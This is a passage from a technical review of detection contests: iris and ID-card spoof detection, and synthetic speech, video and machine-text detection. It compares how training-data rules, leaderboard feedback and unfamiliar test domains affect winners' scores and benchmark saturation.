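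The entrants had training data for both familiar types, so the missing training set may not explain the result. The winning team had built its detector specifically for prints and patterned lenses. The organisers also ran four other detectors trained on data from the 2017 contest, much as they would have been if the organisers had supplied the old training set again. These four let through between 46% and 68% of the lenses, so the lens images in 2020 must have differed from the earlier ones in ways that affected the detectors. Das and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar brands and patterns caused the errors of one of the four.

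The entrants lacked training data that resembled the new test. MSU trained its second detector on over 19,000 genuine irises and about 4,000 fakes from a private collection, plus public images of lenses and dead people's eyes. It let through 2.8% of the fakes and rejected 1.6% of genuine irises. Another MSU detector, trained only on private data, let through 4.7% of the fakes. The university had access to the test set but declared that it had not trained on it. The results suggest that the 2020 test was easy with the right training data.

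The good result in the table for images of dead people's eyes may be due to the camera. An IriShield camera took all of these images and none of the genuine ones, so a detector could spot every one of them by learning the camera's marks.

### AI-generated irises in 2023

The 2023 edition again had no training set, only 60 labelled examples. Its test set was not fully hidden, because entrants received the 13,332 test images without labels, ran their own detectors and sent in the scores. LivDet-Iris' *Competition Description* forbids training on these images but relies on entrants to comply.

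Of the 6,832 fakes, 6,000 were synthetic irises from the image generators StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. The organisers declared two winners because the ranking depended on how they averaged the error rates. Fraunhofer IGD won when every fake counted equally. Its entry let through 30% to 53% of the synthetic irises, depending on their quality, and only three of the 832 physical fakes, but it also rejected 35.4% of genuine irises. A team from Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture won when each attack type counted equally. Its entry rejected almost no genuine irises but let through about 95% of the synthetic ones. Under the second method, contact lenses had a seventh of the weight in the APCER, the error rate on fakes, although the test contained just four images of them.

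Tinsley and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of training data better than any comparison between editions. They trained four standard networks on about 141,000 images, then trained them again with 22,997 images from the two generators and as many extra genuine images. The test stayed the same. The first column of errors is for the smaller training set:

| Network | Average error without these synthetic images (%) | Average error with them (%) |
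|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 41.4 | 0.3 |
| ResNet | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| Inception | 43.2 | 0.3 |
| Vision Transformer | 43.4 | 1.1 |

The test was hard almost entirely because the training data lacked one source. The smaller training set contained 10,000 synthetic irises, but from a different source, and all three competing teams had also trained on some synthetic irises. A detector trained on synthetic irises can still fail on those from a new generator, so organisers who want to know whether a domain is new must check the generator as well as the type of attack.

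The experiment also bears on whether re-basing restores a benchmark's ability to distinguish between models. Without the matching images, the four networks made errors on more than 40% of the samples, which left ample room for improvement, but their error rates differed by only two points, so the test barely distinguished between them.

Even with the smaller training set, the networks missed at most four of the 832 physical fakes and rejected under 0.4% of genuine irises. Most entrants could not match that training set, which included tens of thousands of images from Notre Dame, one of the two universities that supplied the test data.

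### The 2025 iris contest

The 2025 edition had three tasks for algorithms and a separate test of complete systems. Dermalog won all four. Its detector was 99.99% accurate on contact lenses made with modern printing and pigments, and the organisers concluded that current methods can detect such lenses. They found the other two tasks still difficult. One used common attacks on a payment system, such as paper prints and doll eyes, and the other used morphs, in which a generative model blends two people's irises.

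IAPR's *Competitions* includes the organisers' outline but no rule on training data. One aim of the contest was to test how well detectors trained on older datasets handle newer lenses, which implies that entrants would bring detectors they had already trained. The organisers may still have supplied data, so the 2025 contest cannot be counted as a third edition under the new rule.

Dermalog's result shows that testing on newer products need not lower the top score. The lens task still may not be saturated, since the other entrants may have scored well below Dermalog. The University of Notre Dame (2025) offers the morphed images to other researchers on request, so they can at least test later detectors on the same task.

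### How much the small fields matter

LivDet's fingerprint contest had 23 algorithms in 2021 and three contact-based systems in 2025. With fewer entrants, the winning score tends to be lower even if the test is no harder. The 2019 results allow a rough estimate of this effect. Across all 220 ways to pick three of that year's 12 algorithms, the best of the three would have scored 95.2% on average, one point below the actual winner, and below 89% in only one case. The number of entrants alone is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy in 2025. But teams do not enter at random, and a contest without training data may deter those that have none of their own.

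The iris contest had only three or four teams in every edition up to 2023, so the small field cannot explain the jump in error in 2020. Which teams took part matters much more. Fourteen teams registered that year, but only three submitted an algorithm. If MSU had entered its second detector as a competitor, the winning average error would have been 2.2%, lower than in any earlier edition, instead of 29.8%. The table of winners would then have shown performance improving under the new rule instead of getting much worse.

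Discriminative power is also harder to measure when few systems enter. Akhtar and colleagues' index compares the first system with the fifth, so it can't be computed for LivDet2025, which had fewer than five. With only three entrants, one bad entry can greatly change the gaps between scores, as Derm C's did in Challenge 1.

### One ID-card test with two training rules

*Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest on forged identity cards that comes closer to a controlled comparison, because its two tracks used the same hidden test under different training rules. In Track 1, entrants trained on a shared set of 12,000 images of artificial cards with designs from 24 countries. In Track 2, they chose their own public and private data. The test contained 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama.

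The organisers ranked entrants by a weighted average of BPCER, the share of genuine cards rejected. They measured it at thresholds that let through 10%, 5% and 1% of attacks, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. They also reported the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where BPCER equals APCER, the share of attacks let through. Lower scores are better on both measures.

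| Team | EER, Track 1 (%) | EER, Track 2 (%) | Weighted BPCER, Track 1 (%) | Weighted BPCER, Track 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragons (winner of Track 1) | 11.3 | Did not enter | 40.5 | Did not enter |
| Incode (winner of Track 2) | Did not enter | 6.4 | Did not enter | 14.8 |
| Idiap | 14.1 | 31.9 | 43.6 | 76.4 |
| IDVC | 22.4 | 23.9 | 74.7 | 67.8 |
| PADINO-v2 | 33.0 | 45.6 | 88.2 | 96.7 |

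Without a prescribed training set, the best result improved and the scores spread out. The weighted BPCERs of the top two teams were 3 points apart in Track 1 and 53 points apart in Track 2. But the wider spread depended heavily on private data. Incode trained on about 130,000 images of authentic documents and 88,000 forgeries, mostly real cases from its own business. The results don't show how Incode's method would have performed with the shared set.

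Idiap's two entries come closest to isolating the effect of data. The team used the same model in both tracks but added its own images to the shared training set in Track 2, where its EER was more than twice as high. The added images were mainly of documents from Switzerland and its neighbours. About 48,000 were genuine and only 6,000 were attacks, none of them composites (cards with altered parts such as a pasted-in face). The added images probably hurt because they were less like the test data and badly balanced. IDVC and PADINO-v2 changed their methods between tracks, so the effect of data cannot be isolated from their results.

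Results from the organisers' own detectors in Track 2 suggest which training data mattered most. With private images of both genuine cards and attacks, the EER was 6.1%. Replacing the private attack images with public ones raised it only to 7.1%, while adding public images of both kinds to the full private set raised it to 8.9%. Tapia and colleagues conclude that access to images of genuine cards makes a large difference, and privacy rules make those images hard to collect or share. This favours companies that already check identity documents.

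## Synthetic audio and video contests that released no data

The LivDet organisers changed their rules and test data at the same time, so it is hard to say why the scores changed. The SAFE contests, for detectors of AI-generated media, have never supplied training data, so there is no earlier edition with training data to compare them with. But entrants received feedback on only some of the test's sources, so the same detectors' results can be compared within a single contest, between sources with feedback and sources without it.

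UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, sponsors the series. The organisers describe the first contest, on speech, in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports on the video contest that followed later in 2025. A third contest, on edited images, ended in early 2026.

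### How a blind contest runs

The audio and video contests used nearly the same procedure:

1. Entrants train a detector on any data they like and put it, with its code, in a private folder on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
2. The organisers' system installs the software that the detector needs and cuts the machine off from the internet. Only then does it load the detector and the test files, so the detector can't send test data out or consult an outside service.
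3. The detector labels each file as real or generated and also gives it a score. The labels determine balanced accuracy, which decides the ranking, so entrants must choose their own threshold. The organisers use the scores to calculate AUC.
4. Entrants see their results on the public part of the test, both overall and for each source. The organisers hide the sources' names, so a team may learn that it does badly on one real source without learning what the source is.
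5. When the contest closes, the organisers rank the teams on the full test, which adds the private sources.

Within each contest, every entry ran on the same type of graphics processor and had the same time limit, 10,000 seconds for audio and 20,000 for video. Teams could submit five times a day in the audio contest and three in the video contest. The public part contained 10 of the 21 real sources in each contest, along with 7 of the 13 speech generators and 6 of the 13 video generators.

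The final ranking includes the public sources, so it still partly rewards tuning to them. A ranking on private data alone can have a different winner. In a 2025 contest on detecting forged identity documents, one team won overall and another did best on the private test set (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025, *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents*).

### Results on raw, processed and disguised speech

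For the audio contest, the organisers collected 200 clips from each source. The real clips ranged from podcasts and audiobooks to Japanese shortwave radio and digitised cassettes. The organisers chose a test on which two existing detectors from an American military research programme each had a balanced accuracy of 0.83. They wanted it to leave room for improvement but be easy enough for entrants to make progress with little feedback.

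The first task used unaltered clips. For the second, the organisers put the generated clips through 18 kinds of ordinary processing, such as MP3 compression and resampling. For the third, they disguised the generated clips by adding car noise or echo, by playing them through a loudspeaker and recording them again, or by doing all of these. They had picked these methods because they fooled the organisers' own detectors most. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions in the first round, which lasted about 70 days. These are the balanced accuracies of the top five:

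| Team | Raw | Processed | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISPL (Politecnico di Milano) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| VIPER-Purdue | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ANON_Peking | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| JAIST-HIS | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| DMF | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

If the 0.83 applied to the final test, the two existing detectors would have beaten every entrant except the winner. The level of the scores therefore depends a good deal on how hard the organisers made the test, and the spread is more informative. On raw speech, the 20 points between first and fifth place put Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index close to zero. But ISPL's lead over the next team shrank on the harder tasks, from 10 points on raw speech to 2 on processed speech and 1 on disguised speech.

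Two teams did better on processed speech than on raw speech. The organisers suggest that processing can make a clip resemble the output of better-known generators. Neural codecs, which compress sound with a neural network, work much like the last stage of many speech generators, and ISPL's balanced accuracy rose to 0.95 on clips that had gone through one. Another possible explanation is that the organisers processed only the generated clips, so a detector could have used traces of processing to identify fakes without getting better at recognising synthetic speech.

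Other kinds of processing lowered ISPL's balanced accuracy to 0.70 with added noise, 0.69 with the speech codec Opus, and 0.67 when the organisers converted clips from MP3 to another format and back. On disguised clips, it detected 39% of the fakes, down from 79% on raw clips.

The breakdown by source also shows where the detectors mistook real clips for fakes. ISPL correctly labeled about 90% or more of the clips from each of 20 real sources, but its balanced accuracy on the Arabic Speech Corpus implies that it called about 55% of those clips fake. VIPER-Purdue called nearly all of the Arabic clips fake. These clips were in the public part, so both teams could see throughout the contest that they were failing on one real source, though they could not see that it was in Arabic.

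### How much entrants gained from feedback

The term "blind" fits an entrant's first submission better than its last. No team's first submission reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on raw speech. ISPL's score rose from 0.52, hardly better than guessing, to 0.87 by the end.

Some of those first attempts may have been trial runs or had badly placed thresholds. Adaptive overfitting can explain only a small part of the rise. With 3,400 clips in the public part, the voting attack that Blum and Hardt describe would add about 3 points to the public score after about 58 submissions, the average per team, and about 7 points after the 350 that the rules allowed. The winner gained 35 points, and its final score includes sources on which it had received no feedback.

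Entrants probably used the feedback to find out which training data worked. ISSF, a University of Michigan team that joined in the second round, started with one public dataset and added others to fix the weaknesses it found. The team's members, Ali, Subramani and colleagues, report in *Multilingual Dataset Integration Strategies for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) that they took second place in two tasks.

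ISPL listed nine training datasets, more than any other team that disclosed its data. ISSF listed six, ANON_Peking and DMF five each, and JAIST-HIS one. The organisers call this anecdotal evidence that training on a wider range of data helps. The evidence is only anecdotal because the teams also used different methods. ISPL, for instance, combined three networks with different designs.

If a contest withholds training data but returns a score for every source, entrants can use those scores to choose their training data, even though they never see or hear a test item. In practice, a detector faces unfamiliar fakes without feedback from a leaderboard, so its results will probably be closer to those of the team's first submission than its last.

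### Public and private speech generators

If feedback had mainly helped teams tune their detectors to the public generators, the detectors should have done clearly worse on the private ones. The size of the difference is uncertain because the organisers' list of generators puts Cartesia in the public part and Seamless in the private part, while their table of results swaps the two. The top five teams' balanced accuracy averaged 0.77 on public generators and 0.72 on private ones under the table's grouping, or 0.76 and 0.74 under the list's.

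Either gap could be due to which generators happened to be in each part. Generators differ so much in difficulty that the larger gap, 5 points, is only about as large as its standard error.

For ISPL the gap was wider, at 8 or 9 points. Balanced accuracy understates the gap because half of that measure is the accuracy on real clips, which is the same for every generator. ISPL detected about 87% of the fake clips from public generators and 70% of those from private ones, and the disagreement between the tables hardly affects these figures.

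ISPL's detector scored worst on Edge and Zonos, both private generators, which the organisers attributed to the generators being newer. That could explain Zonos, since all five teams scored below their own averages on it. But the other four teams all scored above their averages on Edge, so Edge was hard for ISPL's detector in particular, perhaps because nothing in the detector's training data sounded similar.

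On real speech, ISPL did slightly better on the private sources, averaging 0.89 against 0.86 on the public ones. The Arabic clips account for most of the difference.

### The video contest

The video contest drew 12 teams and more than 600 submissions in 90 days. Its organisers took more care to make the fakes comparable. They sampled 100 real videos, had an AI model pick a clear frame from each and describe the content, and gave the same 100 frames and descriptions to each of ten video generators, so a detector couldn't do well on one of these generators merely because its videos showed easier subjects. Three other generators, all in the private part, produced their own kinds of material: talking heads, driving scenes and people in indoor workspaces.

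The winner, GRIP-UNINA from the University of Naples, had an AUC of 0.93 and a balanced accuracy of 0.86. The organisers' baseline, a detector trained on several older generators, had an AUC of 0.74. Neither detector had trained on any of the generators in the test, so familiarity with them cannot explain GRIP-UNINA's lead. The team may have had a better method or better training data, and it could also improve its detector with feedback.

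Scores were still too low for use on a large website. GRIP-UNINA mislabeled 12% of the real videos as fake, and Trapeznikov and colleagues report that no detector could work at a false-alarm rate below 1%. Even at 1%, a site that received a million real videos would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

Averaged over the top five teams, AUC fell from 0.94 on public generators to 0.84 on private ones. The averages hide large differences between teams:

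| Team | Generators in its training data | AUC, public generators | AUC, private generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA | Four, none of them in the test | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ISPL-Realynx (Politecnico di Milano) | More than 45, with limited overlap | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DASH (Sungkyunkwan University) | One, Wan 2.2 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| LEmma1727 (same laboratory as DASH) | One, Wan 2.2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Truebees | Not published | 0.89 | 0.81 |

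Trapeznikov and colleagues stress how well DASH did after training on a single generator. The test included an earlier version of that generator and 12 others, and DASH's AUC was 0.88 or higher on eight of those 12. They conclude that a detector's design and training matter as much as covering many generators.

One training technique helps explain how a detector trained on a single generator can work on others. Most of the top teams passed real videos through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The copy shows the same scene as the original, so a detector can't tell them apart by their content and has to learn the traces that reconstruction leaves. Many video generators use a similar reconstruction step, so those traces may be similar in generators the team has never seen.

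But the table also gives reasons to think coverage matters more than that. DASH had an AUC of only 0.62 on two private generators, and the two teams that trained on one generator lost 14 and 16 points between the public and private parts. ISPL-Realynx, which trained on more than 45 generators, lost 2 points. It ranked fourth of the five teams on public generators and first on private ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were only five teams and two of them used nearly the same approach. But it agrees with the audio contest, where the team with the most training datasets won.

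### What the gap between public and private sources can show

The ten-point fall in the video contest has at least three possible causes. Feedback may have helped teams on the public generators, the private generators may be harder, or the teams' training data may have been more like the public generators' output.

Trapeznikov and colleagues favour the explanation that the generators with the lowest averages are harder to detect. One of these was newer than most, another animated faces to match a soundtrack, and a third produced material that looks like computer graphics. However, the unusual material explains little of the overall gap between public and private generators. Among the ten generators that worked from the same frames and descriptions, the average AUC was 0.94 for the six public ones and between 0.84 and 0.86 for the four private ones. The private figure is a range because the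 printed averages for several private generators do not match the team scores beside them. This mismatch also makes results for single private generators, including DASH's two scores of 0.62, less reliable than the team averages.

The results on real videos are some evidence against a large effect of feedback. Teams received the same kind of feedback on real sources, yet Trapeznikov and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.89 on both the public and the private ones. The individual rows of their table average about 0.91 for public sources and 0.87 for private ones, so there may be a small gap. Much of it comes from two private sources, television talk shows and dashcam footage. On the dashcam videos, ISPL-Realynx scored an AUC of 0.49, which is about chance, while DASH scored 0.95.

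A test that was harder for everyone would also not explain why one team lost 2 points and another lost 16. Those differences must come from the detectors, including the data used to build them, or from how each team used its feedback. The contest is therefore better evidence of which detectors work on sources their makers could not tune to than of why the average fell.

Organisers could separate feedback from difficulty by swapping the parts. Half of the teams would get feedback on one group of generators, A, and half on the other group, B. Call the benefit of feedback f and the extra difficulty of group B d. Then, apart from chance differences between the two halves,

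teams with feedback on A: score on A − score on B = f + d

teams with feedback on B: score on B − score on A = f − d

The average of the two differences is f, the effect of feedback. Suppose the first half of the teams scored 10 points higher on A than on B, and the second half scored 4 points lower on B than on A. Feedback would add (10 − 4) / 2 = 3 points, and B would be 7 points harder. An easier check would be to compare each team's first and last submissions on both parts. The first came before any feedback, so feedback did not cause any gap already present in it. The organisers could also run a detector that nobody had tuned to the contest, such as their own baseline, and report its results on each part.

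### Losses from ordinary video processing

The second task of the video contest is closer to a controlled experiment. The organisers took 78 generated and 84 real videos and applied 14 kinds of processing to every one of them. Unlike in the audio contest, they treated real and generated videos alike, so processing was no clue to the answer. The content and the generators also stayed the same, so only the processing can account for the differences between these average AUCs of the top five teams:

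| Processing | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Changed speed, enlargement or added captions | 0.83 |
| Black border or changed frame rate | 0.82 |
| Motion blur | 0.81 |
| Reduced size or H.265 compression | 0.79 |
| Colour correction | 0.78 |
| H.264 or AV1 compression | 0.77 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.74 |
| Added noise | 0.72 |
| Filming the screen with another camera | 0.62 |

People or websites routinely do most of these things to a video before anyone else sees it. Nearly all the original files were already in H.264 format. Compressing them again in that format caused a drop of 11 points, and even adding a plain black border caused a drop of 6.

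The type of error depended on the processing and on the detector. Noise made GRIP-UNINA's detector miss more fakes but did not increase its false alarms. Filming a screen made real videos look more like generated ones, the opposite of what Trapeznikov and colleagues expected. Over the whole task, ISPL-Realynx went from calling 16% of real videos fake to calling 41% fake, while it still caught 82% of the generated ones. Its threshold no longer suited the material, but a new threshold would have solved only part of the problem, because its AUC also fell from 0.92 to 0.77.

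Processing the videos created plenty of room for improvement but did not make the leading teams easier to tell apart. The best balanced accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and the gap between the first and fifth of these teams narrowed from 9 points to 8. Akhtar and colleagues' index moved toward saturation, rising from roughly 0.27 to 0.48, though it remained far below their threshold for high saturation. The real uncertainty is larger than the index's formula assumes, because the 2,268 processed files came from only 162 videos.

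### The image-editing contest

The 2026 contest moved from wholly generated media to partly altered images. The host workshop's page, WACV's *SynRDinBAS*, lists tasks such as finding where an object had been added or removed and sorting images into untouched, partly synthetic and fully synthetic. Entrants had to mark the altered region as well as give a verdict, and the planned measures included how much the marked region overlapped the true one.

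The organisers kept the procedure largely blind. Entrants packaged their detectors and uploaded them to a testing platform run by the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, which tested them on private data. This time, entrants got a small public pilot set that showed the data format, but scores on it did not count. Boutros, Caldeira and colleagues write in *Synthetic Realities and Data in Biometric Analysis and Security* that the organisers would have no access to the submitted models. This protects entrants' trade secrets, but also prevents the organisers from retraining a detector on other data to find out why it won.

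ISPL-Realynx came first in every task, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026). The same laboratory had won the audio contest and come second in the video contest, one point of balanced accuracy behind GRIP-UNINA. This record across three media is unlikely to be luck, but it could reflect better methods, better data or both, because in the audio and video contests the laboratory also had the widest range of training data of any team that disclosed its sources.

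## Contests that supply training data but test on other domains

Entrants in the SAFE contests faced unfamiliar sources and had no shared training set, and either factor could explain the low scores. Other contests also test on a new domain but give every entrant a training set. If scores fall and spread out in those contests too, organisers can make a saturated benchmark informative again without withholding training data.

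### A test with nothing unfamiliar

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with the same domains in training and testing. It used RAID, a large collection of human-written and machine-written text, to test whether detectors can handle many genres and language models at once when the training data cover all of them. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors over three months. Several caught more than 99% of the machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the human-written ones, which left them less than one percentage point to gain in detection rate.

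A false-alarm rate of 5% is lenient, since a teacher who checks 200 honest essays at that rate would wrongly accuse about ten students. The organisers might have separated the leaders again without new data by allowing fewer false alarms.

High scores on RAID may also be partly due to the dataset itself. Thorat (2026) reports in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* that a network with only 4 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.967 on RAID's test set, which is competitive with much larger detectors. He suspects that datasets like RAID contain accidental surface cues that mark a text as human or machine-written.

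### PAN 2024 and 2025

PAN, a long-running series of contests on text forensics, added a task on machine-written text in 2024. The organisers supply training data but let entrants add their own. They started with the easiest version of the problem, in which a detector sees two texts, exactly one of them by a human, and has to pick the human one. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers collected 1,359 American news articles from 2021, before GPT-3.5 came out. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the articles, and a range of language models wrote new ones from the summaries. Entrants received 1,087 of the human articles with machine-written counterparts, and the organisers kept the other 272 for the test.

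They also tested the detectors on 70 variants of the task. Some cut the texts to 35 words, some replaced letters with lookalike characters, and some used German. Five of the variants came from ELOQUENT, a partner contest whose entrants try to produce machine text that fools the detectors.

The main test turned out to be easy. A year later, Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN*, wrote that the first edition had been little challenge, against their expectations, even with disguised texts. Scores in the table are averages of five measures, including AUC and a form of accuracy that allows a detector to abstain:

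| Test | Best | Second | Fifth | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, main test | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.957 | 0.928 |
| 2024, all 70 variants | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.851 | 0.741 |
| 2025 | 0.989 | 0.929 | 0.924 | 0.922 |
| 2026 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.911 | 0.968 |

In 2024, the variants widened the gap between first and fifth place from 4 points to 7. They also changed the order of the systems. The two rankings have a Kendall's τ of 0.66, which means they put about 83% of the pairs of systems in the same order. One system dropped from second to 14th, but it failed to run on the short texts, so the organisers had to estimate that part of its score. Another rose from ninth to third with a simple method based on how often 1,000 terms occur. It scored almost perfectly on the German texts, even though its vocabulary came from English ones.

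Most of these variants, however, were the same news articles, shortened or disguised, rather than text from new domains. The organisers also deducted half a standard deviation from every score to penalise erratic systems, so part of the drop from 0.995 to 0.924 may reflect uneven results rather than a lower average.

The organisers made the 2025 edition harder. Detectors received one text at a time, with no human counterpart for comparison. The test drew on the same collections of essays, fiction and news as the training set, but added disguised texts, new ELOQUENT entries and texts from OpenAI's o1 models, which the organisers had kept out of the training data.

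Macko's detector, mdok, scored 0.989. The next eight teams scored between 0.922 and 0.929, about the same as the organisers' baseline, a simple classifier that counts short word sequences. If one treats the composite score as an accuracy on the 5,370 test texts, Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is 0.02 when calculated from the first and fifth teams' scores, and 0.98 without the winner. The contest therefore separated mdok from the other systems but could not rank the teams behind it.

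Macko had fine-tuned a language model with 14 billion parameters, disguising part of the training data with lookalike characters. He then chose between versions by their scores on 2,000 texts from 18 other detection datasets in seven languages. His lead may owe a good deal to this outside check, which the supplied validation data could not provide. The organisers' baseline shows how misleading those data were. It scores 0.978 on the validation texts according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), which still uses the 2025 set, but it scored only 0.922 on the 2025 test. (The first figure may be flattering, since the organisers appear to have taken the baseline's vocabulary from the validation texts.)

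Detectors had little trouble with the unfamiliar o1 texts, although the organisers had earlier found that model much harder to detect when the training data came only from other models. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that the similar GPT-4.5 texts in the training set helped, or that 300 test texts were too few.

Disguising the generated text worked better. Asking a model to write like a seven-year-old fooled most detectors. Automatic paraphrasing did too, but it often garbled the text. Both disguises fooled the ten best systems more often than they fooled the others, which suggests that the best systems had overfitted to the training data. Macko's detector missed 42% of the paraphrased texts, but no other disguise affected it.

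The ELOQUENT entries were also hard, partly because they were about other topics. On average, detectors wrongly flagged 15% of ELOQUENT's human texts. The organisers trace these errors to two of the 22 texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. But two texts could account for a rate of at most 9%, so detectors must have flagged others too. A sample of 22 texts is also too small to show how much a change of topic matters.

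### The 2026 edition and a changed threshold

For 2026, PAN's organisers told language models to imitate particular human authors. They announced that the test would include surprise generators and ways of disguising text, but under PAN's rules the test texts would come from the same domain as before.

The three best teams scored between 0.968 and 0.975, and the fourth scored 0.921. The organisers also ran mdok again, and it scored 0.968, which only two teams beat, both by less than 0.01. The contest still separated strong systems from weak ones, but the strong ones were again close together near the top. The useful range of scores was also narrower than 0 to 1, because about three quarters of the test texts were machine-written and a detector that labelled every text machine-written scored 0.728.

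With mdok as an anchor system, the 2026 test looks about two points harder than the 2025 one. Thorat's three detectors, which he ran on both tests, give a different picture:

| Detector | Score on 2025 test | Score on 2026 test | AUC on 2025 test | AUC on 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdok | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| DeBERTa | 0.977 | 0.882 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| ModernBERT, recalibrated | 0.949 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.993 |
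| ModernBERT | 0.924 | 0.960 | 0.984 | 0.994 |

Thorat's best detector on the 2025 test was his worst on the 2026 test, where it lost almost ten points while the other two gained. Its AUC barely changed, so the drop came from scores that no longer fitted the fixed threshold of 0.5. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores after training, moved ModernBERT from 0.960 to 0.974 and into second place. Calibration therefore accounts for part of the differences between the leading systems in 2026. The top three teams and mdok had AUCs within one point of each other, all at 0.989 or above.

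### Sorting mixed human and machine text

PAN's second task in 2025 comes closest to isolating a change of domain, because it barred outside training data. Entrants could still alter the supplied texts, for example by swapping in synonyms, and could start from pretrained language models. Detectors had to sort texts into six categories, from fully human to machine-written with human edits. The organisers supplied about 289,000 training texts and 73,000 development texts from existing collections. They tested on 141,000 texts from nine other collections, four of which they had compiled themselves.

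Bevendorff and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.65 on the test texts, compared with 0.48 for the baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa network. F1 combines the share of a category's texts that a detector finds (recall) with the share of the texts it assigns to that category that belong there (precision), and the contest averaged it over the six categories. The baseline's F1 had been 0.61 on the development texts. Its average recall fell further, from 69% to 48%. Its accuracy stayed at 57%, probably because half of the development texts belonged to a category that it classified poorly, compared with 16% of the test texts. Accuracy alone would therefore have suggested that the new collections were no harder.

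The average also hides where the entrants differed. The table gives the recall for each category:

| Category | Training texts | Winner (%) | Fifth team (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75,270 | 62.7 | 75.2 | 42.8 |
| Human, polished by a machine | 95,398 | 85.2 | 74.9 | 85.9 |
| Machine, disguised by a machine | 91,232 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 56.0 |
| Human start, machine continuation | 10,740 | 73.5 | 26.5 | 14.7 |
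| Deeply mixed | 14,910 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 87.6 |
| Machine, edited by a human | 1,368 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The winner, another version of mdok, led the fifth team by 7.6 points of average recall, all of it from texts that a human had started and a machine had continued. Every entrant found less than 10% of the texts in the last category, which made up less than half a percent of the training data. The low recall may therefore reflect a shortage of examples as much as a new domain. This category lowered every team's average but barely distinguished the teams, so a contest can look hard because of one uninformative category.

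The test collections also differed in how new they were. One consisted of machine-polished versions of 300 human texts from a collection that had also supplied training data. The baseline scored 84% on it and the winner 76%. Sharing a genre with the training data is evidently a poor indication of how close a test is to that data. Two other collections both contained academic peer reviews, a genre that also appeared in training, but the winner was right on 97% of the texts in one and 53% in the other.

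The mixed-text task did not return in 2026, so nobody has yet measured whether a second year of work on those collections would close the gap.

### Training on mathematics, testing on business

In 2026, PAN introduced another new task, on reasoning, with a much larger change of domain. A detector reads a worked solution to a problem and decides whether a human or an AI wrote it (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). The training data were all mathematics, but according to Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, 84% of the test came from other domains, mostly business, with some finance and coding. The organisers had mentioned coding and finance in their plan, so entrants had some warning.

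Condrey's first classifier had an F1 of 0.97 on validation data, which were also mathematics, and 0.69 on the test data. He traced the drop to cues that were absent or less common in the test data. One feature detected the label "Final Answer", which the model DeepSeek-R1 adds to its solutions. The label appeared in 94% of the training data and none of the test data. Another feature detected a command that draws a box around a mathematical result, and the command's frequency fell from 99% to 29%.

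He then dropped the dead features and added measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words that occur only once. Although these measures apply to any text, they raised the validation score by 17 points and the test score by only one. A feature can be present in a new domain and still separate the classes less well there.

The scores were spread out, with the top five of nine teams at F1 scores of 0.85, 0.83, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.72. Condrey won, but mostly without the training data. His final system used two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge each solution, and used his trained classifier only when their verdicts differed. The rules allowed outside models, so supplying a training set did not ensure that all entrants' systems had learned from the same data. The winning system relied on whatever Anthropic had trained its models on, which certainly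 included business and finance.

A second part of the task asked whether an AI's reasoning was safe. The training examples ran to 40 steps or more in a single language, while the test examples averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. Seven teams took part, and the best F1 was 0.75. These are the results of four simpler methods that Condrey tried:

| Method | F1 on validation | F1 on test |
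|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Word frequencies | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Rules that look for refusals | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Classifier with 28 hand-made features | 0.50 | 0.36 |

In Condrey's figures, the two methods that led on validation also led on the test, in the opposite order. This doesn't support his description of the relationship between validation and test scores as inverse. As in Miller and colleagues' experiments, old scores still separated better methods from worse ones but did not identify the best.

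### New machines in the DCASE contests

DCASE, a series of contests on recognising sounds, has a task on detecting faulty machines from the sounds they make. Real faults are rare and varied, so the training recordings contain only normal sounds, and a detector has to flag sounds that differ from them.

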